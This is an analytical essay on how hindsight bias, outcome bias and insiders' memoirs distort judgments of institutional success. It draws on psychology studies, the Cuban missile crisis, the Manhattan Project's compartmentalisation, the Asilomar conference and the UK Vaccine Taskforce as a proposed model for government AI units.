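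The students had met plenty of surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had called impossible happened, as did 16% of those they had put at 5%. In the forecasts they remembered making, these surprises almost disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth explain why that matters with the example of someone who gave an event a 30% chance and remembers having said 50%. That person resolves to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance, and so is surprised again when another 30% event happens.

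Officials have more reason to protect a reputation as forecasters than the students in the Nixon study did. A chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies that study to intelligence analysts and observes that they rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. A memoir can suffer from both faulty memory and this reluctance to show surprise, and a reader cannot tell them apart.

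Fischhoff also ran experiments on people who had made no forecast. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes giving students a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff gave other students false endings, and each group thought its own ending had been more likely all along. Across all his passages, telling people an ending raised the probability they gave it by about 11 percentage points. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, the increase was still 9 points.

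The endings also changed which facts looked important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8. Those given no ending rated it 4.3, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Memoirists also judge relevance when they choose what to include. They might describe an agency's early quarrels with the finance ministry as formative if the project succeeded, or as an ignored warning if it failed. Their selection of facts can therefore mislead even when each fact is true.

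Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, close to the 0.35 or so that a correlation of 0.17 converts to. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the answer gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. Both papers found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, and the 2004 paper found smaller ones for real events and case histories, so the average probably overstates the bias in historical judgments.

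Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Using the task in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, used the same task and found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians.

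A memoirist's task is closer to that of the participants in the Nixon study, who had to recall their own earlier opinions, and the evidence on that task is better. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues, again found that people remembered their earlier judgments as closer to the facts than they had been. Groß and colleagues had also found that people who showed this bias made better estimates about new cases, so the bias may be a side effect of learning.

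A shift of a few percentage points would hardly matter in a single statement. But a memoir contains hundreds of statements about what people expected, and knowing the outcome shifts them all in the same direction, so reading more of them does not average out the error.

### The same operation with two results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

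The students knew the odds as well as the physician did, so learning that the man died gave them no new information about the decision. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions 0.70 higher on average when they succeeded. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. In other experiments, Baron and Hershey used gambles for money and found that people thought better of a gambler's reasoning when the option the gambler had turned down went badly. In the same way, an agency looks wiser after a rival's approach fails, even if the agency's leaders could not have foreseen the failure.

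*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78, and those that ended badly scored 0.68. Most participants thought that outcomes should count. The usual account of outcome bias, that people break a rule they believe in, relies on a few students who told Baron and Hershey the opposite. Only 44 participants agreed with those students, and even they rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, though the group is too small to measure the gap well.

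*Hindsight wisdom* (1995) found that professionals do this too. Israel Defense Forces officers judged military decisions partly by their results, and bad results influenced them more than good ones. But the effect may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems.

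Blank and colleagues looked for both biases in opinions about a real institution. About two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics, they surveyed 282 people in Britain and Germany. The better people thought the Games had gone, the better they judged the International Olympic Committee's decision, seven years earlier, to award them to London (the correlation was 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). Feeling that a good result had been foreseeable separately raised their opinion of the decision. Some people may have rated both the Games and the decision highly because they liked London, and a survey can't rule that out. But if the two effects are separate, a historian who establishes how uncertain things looked at the time has dealt with only one of them.

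### Groups that heard they had done well

In 1975 the management researcher Barry Staw found that people's descriptions of their own group also depend on how well they are told it performed. He had small groups of students estimate a company's sales and earnings from its financial data, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. Members of the groups told they had done well reported more cohesion, better communication, stronger motivation and more openness to change than members of the other groups.

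Staw was criticising a common kind of research, in which investigators ask people in strong and weak organisations about their working practices and treat the differences as causes of performance. The same objection applies to a successful agency's stories about its culture. Former staff say that everyone trusted each other, that juniors could challenge the director and that nobody cared about rank. They might say much the same if the agency had worked like any other and happened to succeed. Interviewing thirty of them does not help, because all thirty know the result. Staw's students misjudged what had gone on while they worked, whereas Conway and Ross's students misremembered how good their skills had been before the course.

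The obvious criticism is that his groups had worked together only briefly and had little to go on except the score. People who have shared an office for three years have seen much more, so a result should sway them less. Later experiments, published by Martell and Willis in 1993, also suggest that telling observers a group did well mainly makes them readier to say it did good things, and does much less damage to their ability to distinguish what it did from what it didn't. If that is right, "we communicated well" is nearly worthless as evidence from a member of a successful agency, but "the chemists and the engineers met every Tuesday" may be sound.

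Staw also did not show that teamwork is unimportant. It may well help agencies succeed, but members who already know the result are poor judges of whether it did. A staff survey or resignation letter from the middle of the project is better evidence, even if a bad mood affected what people wrote.

### Luck in nuclear crises

Staw decided at random which groups heard good news, but the leaders of a real institution may never learn how much chance helped them. In a 2017 article, "The unbearable lightness of luck", the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, argued that scholars and officials are too confident that leaders can control nuclear crises. Every crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, and people take this as a sign that the leaders were in control. Pelopidas attributes the outcome to luck when avoiding war depended on something outside the leaders' control,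 or on their control failing.

A famous example from the Cuban missile crisis supports his side. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. American officials did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo, so Robert Kennedy could not have described the danger in *Thirteen Days*, however candid he was. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to two other officers. But Orlov's account is also an insider's. It became public forty years later, and some other Soviet submariners have disputed it.

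Some of the Americans also credited luck. Robert McNamara said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that "it was luck that prevented nuclear war", which takes credit away from a group he belonged to. Dean Acheson had called his 1969 review of *Thirteen Days* a homage to "plain dumb luck". His claim deserves less weight because he had argued for air strikes and lost, and crediting luck for the outcome implied that he had not been wrong.

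Defenders of crisis management can point to decisions that clearly mattered. On the same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to attack the responsible missile site if this happened, but he held back. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next morning. Both men wanted the crisis to end quickly, and a shorter crisis leaves less time for accidents.

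Skill and luck may both have helped leaders avoid nuclear war. Suppose each day of the crisis carried a 2% chance of an accident that started one. The total risk would be about 23% over thirteen days and 45% over thirty. By ending the crisis in thirteen days instead of thirty, leaders would have roughly halved the risk but still needed some luck. Nobody knows the real daily risk, though. Fischhoff makes a similar point about the whole decade. If someone says the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was nil, 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove them wrong. The only estimate we can rule out is 100%, because no nuclear war happened.

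### How much a good result should count

Ignoring results altogether would be a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that if we know nothing about a decision except that it ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. They add that results are most useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew. Many memoirists have such a motive, so the less a reader trusts the memoir, the more the result should count.

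How much an outcome should count depends on what the reader already knew. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue. After two of each, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, it is right to conclude that blue was more likely than it had seemed. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimate rises from 50% to 57%. But Baron and Hershey point out that someone who draws cards from an ordinary pack and puts each one back learns nothing about the proportion of red cards.

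The same reasoning works for an agency. Suppose a researcher thinks its leaders were equally likely to have chosen their plan soundly or carelessly. The researcher also thinks that sound plans succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 40%. Of 100 such agencies, 50 chose soundly and 40 of those succeed, while 50 chose carelessly and 20 of those succeed. So 40 of the 60 successes followed a sound choice, and news of a success should raise the researcher's confidence that the choice was sound from 50% to 67%. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 80 divided by 40, which is 2. Other assumptions give very different answers.

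| Kind of project | Sound plans that succeed | Careless plans that succeed | Chance the plan was sound, after a success | Chance the plan was sound, after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| So well funded that most plans work | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Long shot | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Result depends on luck alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Success is strong evidence of good leadership when careless people seldom achieve it. It is almost no evidence when money and emergency powers would have made most plans succeed, and wartime agencies often had both. Failure at a long shot is weak evidence against the people who tried, which is a reason to judge failed agencies less harshly than their critics usually do.

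Readers can still mistakenly count the result twice. Someone who has moved from 50% to 67% because the agency succeeded may then read a memoir that praises its careful decision-making, treat that as equally strong evidence, and arrive at 80%. But if Staw is right, the staff would have praised their decision-making after almost any success, so the memoir should change the reader's estimate very little. Hindsight bias can also distort the success rates, since a reader who knows that a plan worked will probably think that plans like it usually do.

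Psychologists have argued about whether judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Hershey and Baron objected in 1992 that some studies of the practice had not shown that the judgments were mistaken. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that researchers can study how people use outcomes without settling that question. Someone who wants to copy an agency does have to settle it, because copying the agency does not guarantee the same result.

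### Forecasts on paper

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. The best material for that is whatever insiders wrote down before they knew the outcome.

On 30 December 1944, General Groves wrote to the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945, with the force of 10,000 tons of TNT. He expected about 500 tons from the first implosion bomb. The Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, with a force of about 15,000 tons, and the implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later, with about 21,000. Groves was right about the date, fairly close on one bomb and wrong by a factor of about forty on the other. Nobody could work out how accurate his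 forecasts had been from a 1962 memoir, when every reader knew that both bombs had worked.

Written forecasts need source criticism too. Groves was writing to a superior who would plan operations around his figures, so he had good reason not to promise too much. Officials asking for money are tempted to overpromise. A forecast is most useful when it gives a date or a number and its author would have suffered for being wrong in either direction. A vague forecast, such as "good prospects of success", lets its author decide later what it meant.

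Spending can also reveal doubts that nobody stated. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of separating uranium at once, and people who are sure which method will work do not pay for the others. If a former official claims to have known the answer from the start, financial records may show how long the agency kept paying for alternatives.

Researchers can protect their own judgment in much the same way. They can read the files only up to the day of the decision, write down what they think the chances were, and then read on.

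## Did the agency's design cause its success?

Groves could forecast when the uranium bomb would be ready, but that doesn't explain why the project finished when it did. His explanation included compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker learned only what the job required. In *Now It Can Be Told* he calls the rule "the very heart of security", and he thought it also made the project more efficient because people stuck to their own work. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), a blog post, quotes extracts from the book and takes its title from a sentence by Groves that ends "that, and nothing more". An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule, so it matters whether it worked.

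### One project and its imaginary twin

Claims about why the Manhattan Project succeeded are hard to test because there was only one such project. In statistical terms, if the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one is negative, the cases are too few to determine which cause mattered (Fearon 1991, *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*). With one project and one possible cause, the result is minus one. It is minus five with the five causes Groves gives near the end of his book: a clear objective, the division of the work into separate tasks, undivided authority, heavy use of existing companies and universities, and the government's full backing.

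Fearon sees only two ways to test whether compartmentalisation helped the Manhattan Project succeed. A researcher can compare it with similar real projects, including some that were not compartmentalised, or can imagine the project without compartmentalisation and argue about what would have happened. People who draw a lesson from a single agency usually rely on an imaginary case without noticing. When Groves writes that compartmentalisation made the work efficient, he implies that the same project would have gone more slowly without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past condition had been different.

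Many historians dislike counterfactuals. A. J. P. Taylor thought a historian should never speculate about what did not happen, and E. H. Carr dismissed the exercise as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarizes the complaint that people pick turning points arbitrarily, guess at what came next, and end up confirming what they already believed. The habit goes back at least to the Roman historian Livy, who considered what would have happened if Alexander the Great had invaded Italy and concluded that Rome would have beaten him.

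This objection would rule out causal lessons too. Carr himself described history as a study of causes, and saying that something caused a result nearly always means that the result would have been different, or less likely, without it. A historian who doesn't describe the alternative still relies on one, but readers can't examine it. Fearon shows that large statistical studies also need a counterfactual. They assume that if the cases had differed in the cause under study, nothing else that affects the result would have changed systematically with it.

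Levy notes that a claim like "Any project with strict secrecy will succeed" can be tested without studying projects that lacked strict secrecy, because it implies nothing in particular about them. But few people, if any, believe secrecy guarantees success, and a director deciding whether to impose it wants to know whether it would make success more likely.

The sceptics are right that an imaginary case has no margin of error. Fearon concedes that everything depends on how plausible the argument is, so what makes an argument plausible matters a good deal.

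### Rules for imagining

The best-known rules come from the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who published six in 1996. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) discusses each one. The researcher should say exactly what changes and what results. The assumptions connecting the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The imagined past should alter as few established facts as possible. The connecting assumptions should also agree with established theory and established statistics, and they should predict something researchers can check in the real world.

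Even the demand for clarity is harder to meet than it sounds. "The Manhattan Project without compartmentalisation" might mean that physicists in Chicago could talk freely to physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. It might also mean that the army told more than 100,000 workers they were making an atomic weapon, in which case the secret would have been out within a month.

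The Chicago version also requires a smaller change to history. Levy argues that the best imaginary cases start from something that nearly happened or that the people involved seriously considered. An option that leaders rejected because it cost too much is a poor starting point, since they would have needed different reasons or resources to choose it. Scientists did ask Groves for more openness, and he allowed it at one site, so we only have to suppose that he also allowed it at a second.

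The consistency rule is the easiest to break without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because inventors would have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. In the Chicago case, Groves might have made up for freer discussion by vetting people more strictly. He already wanted the government to intern Szilard in 1942. A more open laboratory with fewer of its difficult scientists might have been no faster than the real one.

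Fearon rejects a different objection that specialists often make, that the change could never have happened. Perhaps the army of 1942 would never have agreed to an open laboratory in Chicago, but that has no bearing on whether the rule saved time. A critic has to show that the change would have brought other changes that would have altered the result.

Levy also warns that if one event had not happened, later events might have returned history to the same course. McGeorge Bundy, who was advising President Johnson by 1965, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if the attack on the American base at Pleiku had not led the United States further into the Vietnam War, another attack would soon have done so. The same applies to Groves's rule. Vannevar Bush's civilian organisation was already keeping its research groups apart before the army took over, so a project without Groves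 would probably have had some version of the rule. The rule may still have mattered, but Groves may have had less to do with it than he thought.

Claims that depend on long chains of consequences are the least reliable. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. The claim that freer discussion would have ended the war sooner depends on many more steps than the claim that it would have solved one design problem some weeks earlier, which depends on one or two.

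To argue that secrecy mattered more than money, a researcher would have to compare two imaginary projects, one with the secrecy rule and an ordinary budget and one with Groves's budget and no such rule, and show that the first would have done better. Groves's project had both the rule and the budget, so he could not tell from what he saw which of the two would have done better.

Virmajoki does not accept every rule, arguing that a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause, though its consequences are harder to judge. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could produce its own favourite imaginary cases, whereas Virmajoki is content to map the possible pasts that different theories allow. But a government choosing a secrecy rule can adopt only one, and needs some evidence for preferring it.

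### Following the steps

The evidence can come from inside the case. Political scientists call this process tracing: they work through a case step by step, looking for facts that fit one explanation better than its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts these facts into four tests, based on whether failing would rule out an explanation and whether passing would confirm it. The murder and bank examples below come from Bennett and Checkel's *Process tracing* (2015), except for the quarrel.

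| Test | A detective's version | Groves's claim that the rule sped up the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoop: a true explanation must pass, but passing proves little | The suspect was in the state on the day of the murder | The rule was in force where scientists solved the hardest problems |
| Smoking gun: passing is strong proof, but failing proves little | The suspect was holding a smoking gun just after the murder | A wartime report traced a saving of time to the rule |
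| Doubly decisive: passing confirms one explanation and rules out the others | A bank camera filmed the robbers' faces | Records survive from two matched plants, one with the rule and one without |
| Straw in the wind: suggestive either way | The suspect had quarrelled with the victim | Groves remembered that people kept to their tasks |

Groves's claim does worst on the hoop test. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos needed weekly scientific colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. Only the top scientists could take part, and only within the laboratory, but they designed the bomb. If compartmentalization explained the project's speed everywhere, the project's most inventive laboratory should not have needed an exemption. The claim could still hold for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where most of the workforce made the uranium and plutonium.

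In his 1987 memoir, Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district under Groves, describes a production race between the young women who operated the uranium separation machines and Ernest Lawrence's physicists, who had developed them. The women had no idea what they were making. The physicists challenged them to the race and lost because they kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

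In a 1975 lecture, Richard Feynman told a story with the opposite moral. Young soldiers at Los Alamos were running calculations for the implosion bomb on punched-card machines, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the group finished nine problems in three months, nine times as fast.

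Neither story isolates the effect of what workers knew. The women at Oak Ridge also differed from the physicists in training. Feynman's group also began running several problems through the machines at once, which would have made it faster regardless of what the soldiers were told. Both men told their stories decades later, and both stories make their tellers look good. Still, the two are compatible if ignorance did no harm, and perhaps some good, where the steps were fixed, but slowed the work where workers could have improved the method, as seems to have been the case.

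The army's secrecy rule could also have killed people. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, he found staff handling enriched uranium in water without knowing that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. The army had to relax the rule before Los Alamos could explain the danger to the engineers, who then changed the plant. This is better evidence than either of the other stories because Segrè and Feynman both described it and the physics is not in dispute.

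Bennett and Checkel tell researchers to allow for the biases of their sources and to be equally tough on every explanation. They warn against giving one explanation a "first mover advantage" by working through it in detail and bringing in the others only to account for facts that don't fit. Anyone who starts from a memoir is likely to do this, because the author has already arranged the events around one explanation.

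Another possible explanation for the Manhattan Project's success is the quality of its scientists. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the project had made much of their "collective virtuoso performance", especially at Los Alamos. This explanation has its own bias, since famous physicists wrote and spoke about the project far more than plant managers did. Groves's own account gives it some support, though. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, he recalls that the security organisation was unwilling to clear Oppenheimer because of his past associations. Groves had him cleared anyway; otherwise, someone else would have run Los Alamos.

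The written record may never show whether the agency's design caused its success. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, Groves recalls that he avoided written records because "if you put it on paper it became a security hazard." Bennett and Checkel note that missing evidence counts heavily against a claim only when a researcher should expect to find it. Because Groves did not allow wartime memos on efficiency, their absence can't be held against him, but it also leaves his account without their support.

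They also suggest predicting what closed records will contain before those records open. Checkel did this in a study of small groups inside international organisations, and previously classified minutes later confirmed his predictions. If a researcher believes Groves, they could write down now what the next batch of Oak Ridge production reports should contain.

### Comparing real projects

Levy recommends combining imaginary cases with process tracing and, where a close match exists, a real case. A fair candidate for the Manhattan Project is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar during the same war. It also had urgent government backing and many gifted physicists, but its staff discussed their work much more freely. It succeeded too, so a big wartime project could move fast without Groves's rule.

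But the two projects differed in other ways that might matter. Germany and Japan already had their own radar, so the laboratory had little to hide about whether radar was possible. It also did not have to build entire factories to produce a few kilograms of metal. Bennett and Checkel list two standard weaknesses of such comparisons. Similar projects can succeed for different reasons, and no pair is alike in everything but one respect. Process tracing helps with both, because a researcher can check whether a difference between the projects affected the work.

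A detailed reconstruction of one project has the opposite weakness, because it can establish what happened there but leave open how far the finding extends. Bennett and Checkel write that it is almost impossible to know beforehand whether an explanation drawn from one case will prove general or unique. The split between routine production and invention, for example, fits the Manhattan Project well, but it would need testing elsewhere before anyone built an AI laboratory around it.

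### Did the rule keep the secret?

Groves put speed before security, as he showed by clearing Oppenheimer, but he compartmentalised the work mainly to keep it secret. His record on secrecy is mixed. He wanted to hide the work from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, and to surprise Japan with the bomb. He succeeded with Germany. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and the transcripts show several of them refusing to believe the news of Hiroshima. It is less certain how much credit compartmentalisation deserves, because German intelligence in the United States was weak.

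The Soviet Union learned a great deal from Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who all passed on information from Los Alamos, the site with the most open discussion. Groves could fairly have said that this proved the need for compartmentalization. But if Los Alamos had enforced it as strictly as Oak Ridge did, Fuchs and Hall would still have known the most valuable things they gave away, because Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and Hall on implosion experiments. Without the colloquia, Fuchs would have known less about the rest of the programme. Stricter vetting would have protected the implosion design better than stricter compartmentalization. Groves himself blamed the British for clearing Fuchs.

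Secrecy could even reveal information. In 1939 Szilard began urging physicists to hold back papers on fission, and some journals eventually agreed. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, Igor Kurchatov and his Soviet colleagues noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed Moscow to act.

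Ord's warning against leaving AI safety research until late rests on these spies. As Hatz summarises it, even security as good as that at Los Alamos would leave rival teams close behind. This lesson doesn't depend on Groves's account, because the evidence for the leaks comes from Fuchs's 1950 confession and from Soviet cables that American codebreakers read. The claim that a determined wartime government failed to keep its best ideas secret for long is also modest.

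The inference that leaked ideas produce close rivals is weaker. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the implosion bomb by mid-1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until August 1949 because it first had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. Holloway thinks it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the stolen designs probably saved two or three years at most. If computing hardware limits AI developers as uranium limited the Soviet project, a team that stole the key ideas might still be far behind. Ord's warning is strongest if rivals mainly lack ideas.

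### What counts as success

So far "success" has meant finishing the bomb quickly and keeping it secret. The political scientists David Marsh and Allan McConnell proposed in 2010 that a policy can succeed or fail in three respects. Process success concerns how people reached the decision, including whether it was legitimate and had enough support. Programme success, which is what most people mean by "success", concerns whether officials carried out the policy, whether it had the intended effect, and what it cost. Political success concerns whether the policy helped the government's reputation or its chances at the next election.

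Groves himself distinguished the programme's success from the quality of its process. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled not telling a superior about the barrier, a porous material that one of the uranium plants needed and that his engineers could not make. "It worked out very well," he said, but it would have been "a terrible affair" if he had failed, and nobody in the superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling". He still thought the process was wrong despite the good result, and few memoirists avoid outcome bias so well. His remark also weakens the case for citing the Manhattan Project as a reason to leave the head of an AI programme unsupervised.

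The same distinctions help with a precedent that scientists like much better. By 1974 biologists could join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues worried that an ordinary laboratory bacterium might acquire a gene for cancer or antibiotic resistance. They published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and this scheme became the main basis of the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976.

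In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg remembered the meeting as a success. He argued that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that research had gone ahead safely ever since. He doubted that the method would work as well for later controversies, partly because so many scientists now work for companies. His doubt makes the essay more credible, because the organiser of a famous meeting has a motive to recommend more of them.

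J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the history and politics of biology, thinks the story of Asilomar's success does harm. On his account, people remember the meeting as proof that scientists should decide which risks deserve attention, while the public and the law follow. The meeting dealt with recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would leave aside biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering, including its use on people. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, made similar criticisms. He was also an insider, having sat on the Cambridge board that reviewed the research.

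Berg and his critics mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which kind of success matters. Berg later acknowledged that the meeting had left ethics out, and defended the choice because the immediate question was whether experiments due to start within months were safe. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people reach agreement in under four days, so what Hurlbut counts as a failure of process may be part of why Berg could count the programme a success.

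The programme's success is also hard to establish. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research, but one would expect that whether the precautions worked or the experiments were never very dangerous. NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years because scientists had come to think the risks were lower than they had feared.

The country might have had rules even without the meeting. NIH had set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974, four months before Asilomar, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. The conference gave the committee a draft and the backing of the leading scientists in the field. A fair guess is that there would still have been guidelines without Asilomar, but later and with more argument. The political effect is even less clear. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed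 none, which pleased most biologists and disappointed people who wanted a law.

Local officials and residents also made rules. Issues in Science and Technology describes a public hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, on the evening NIH announced its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened the hearing and told the scientists that "the debate must take place in the public forum". A board that included ordinary residents then met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines, with its own biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other university towns held their own debates.

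The essay credits this process with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. This causal claim about one city needs the same scrutiny as Groves's. Genentech, the company that did most to start the industry, opened near San Francisco in 1976, before Cambridge had an ordinance, and a large cluster of companies grew up around it. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted investors under almost any local rules. The hearings may have headed off a ban that the city council was threatening, which could be checked in the council's records.

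## How well do insiders explain the UK Vaccine Taskforce, now a model for AI units?

Accounts of the UK Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, influenced other people's plans within six years, while Groves's and Berg's accounts had decades to do so. On 24 July 2026 the British government announced an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. According to the press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Vaccine Taskforce showed what an empowered unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do.

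Treating the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for AI units involves four claims: it had real power and answered to the Prime Minister, those features produced its results, the results were better than the usual arrangements would have given, and a similar unit can do as well with AI. Most of the evidence comes from people who ran the taskforce, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since questioned some of them under oath and shown them their own emails.

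The main events are not in dispute. In spring 2020 Vallance and a group of civil servants created the taskforce inside the business department to find promising vaccines and pay for them before anyone knew whether they worked. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired it from May to December. The taskforce reached agreements for seven vaccines. On 2 December the medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved the one made by Pfizer and BioNTech, and six days later 90-year-old Margaret Keenan received the first dose outside a trial. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) calls this dose a world first in one place and a first for the Western world in another. Only the second is right, because Russia and China were already giving people their own vaccines.

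### One witness, several accounts

Bingham drew lessons from the taskforce in Oxford's Romanes Lecture in November 2021, where she criticised Whitehall's lack of scientific and industrial skills. The next year she and Tim Hames published a book about the taskforce, *The Long Shot*. In her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2024) explains that much of the text comes from the book, that she used official documents to refresh her memory and that government lawyers helped her prepare it. When she testified in January 2025, counsel showed pages of the book on screen and went through its five recommendations (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The lecture, book, statement and testimony all come from Bingham, so they are not four independent sources.

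Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company GSK, reviewed the taskforce in July 2020 at Bingham's request and praised its team highly. In her statement, Bingham says that parts of the government were criticising the taskforce unfairly, that it "needed some protection against these attacks", and that she wanted to answer the suggestion that her team lacked competence. Sykes wrote a second review that December, and in the foreword to the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020) he discloses that Bingham had approached him. The trade press still called the review independent, for example in Rees (2020), *Report finds UK Vaccine Taskforce worked “decisively” in fight against COVID-19*. Sykes chaired the taskforce from 2021 to 2022.

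His first review is still useful because it dates from July 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had finished its trials, so his good opinion of the team did not come from hindsight. He added that "time will tell as to the results". The review is evidence that an experienced industry executive thought the taskforce had hired the right people, but poor evidence that a sceptic would have agreed.

The fullest published analysis by insiders is *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce* (Carroll, Van-Tam and colleagues, 2024), in the *Journal of Medical Economics*. It attributes the taskforce's success to a clear mission, an expert team, a willingness to take risks and managers with the power to decide. Two of its five authors, the deputy chief medical officer Jonathan Van-Tam and the programme director Ruth Todd, sat on Bingham's steering group. A third, Stuart Carroll, advised the taskforce on policy,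 and Van-Tam and another co-author were supervising his doctorate. An earlier conference abstract, *Lessons from the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce* (Bell, Van-Tam and colleagues), lists Carroll's employer as Moderna, one of the taskforce's suppliers.

Carroll and colleagues say that each of their factors was necessary, but they do not offer the evidence they would need to know that, which is a similar unit that lacked one of the factors and failed. Their subtitle also praises the taskforce as "an apotheosis in mission, purpose and handling risk", which is unusual for an evaluation.

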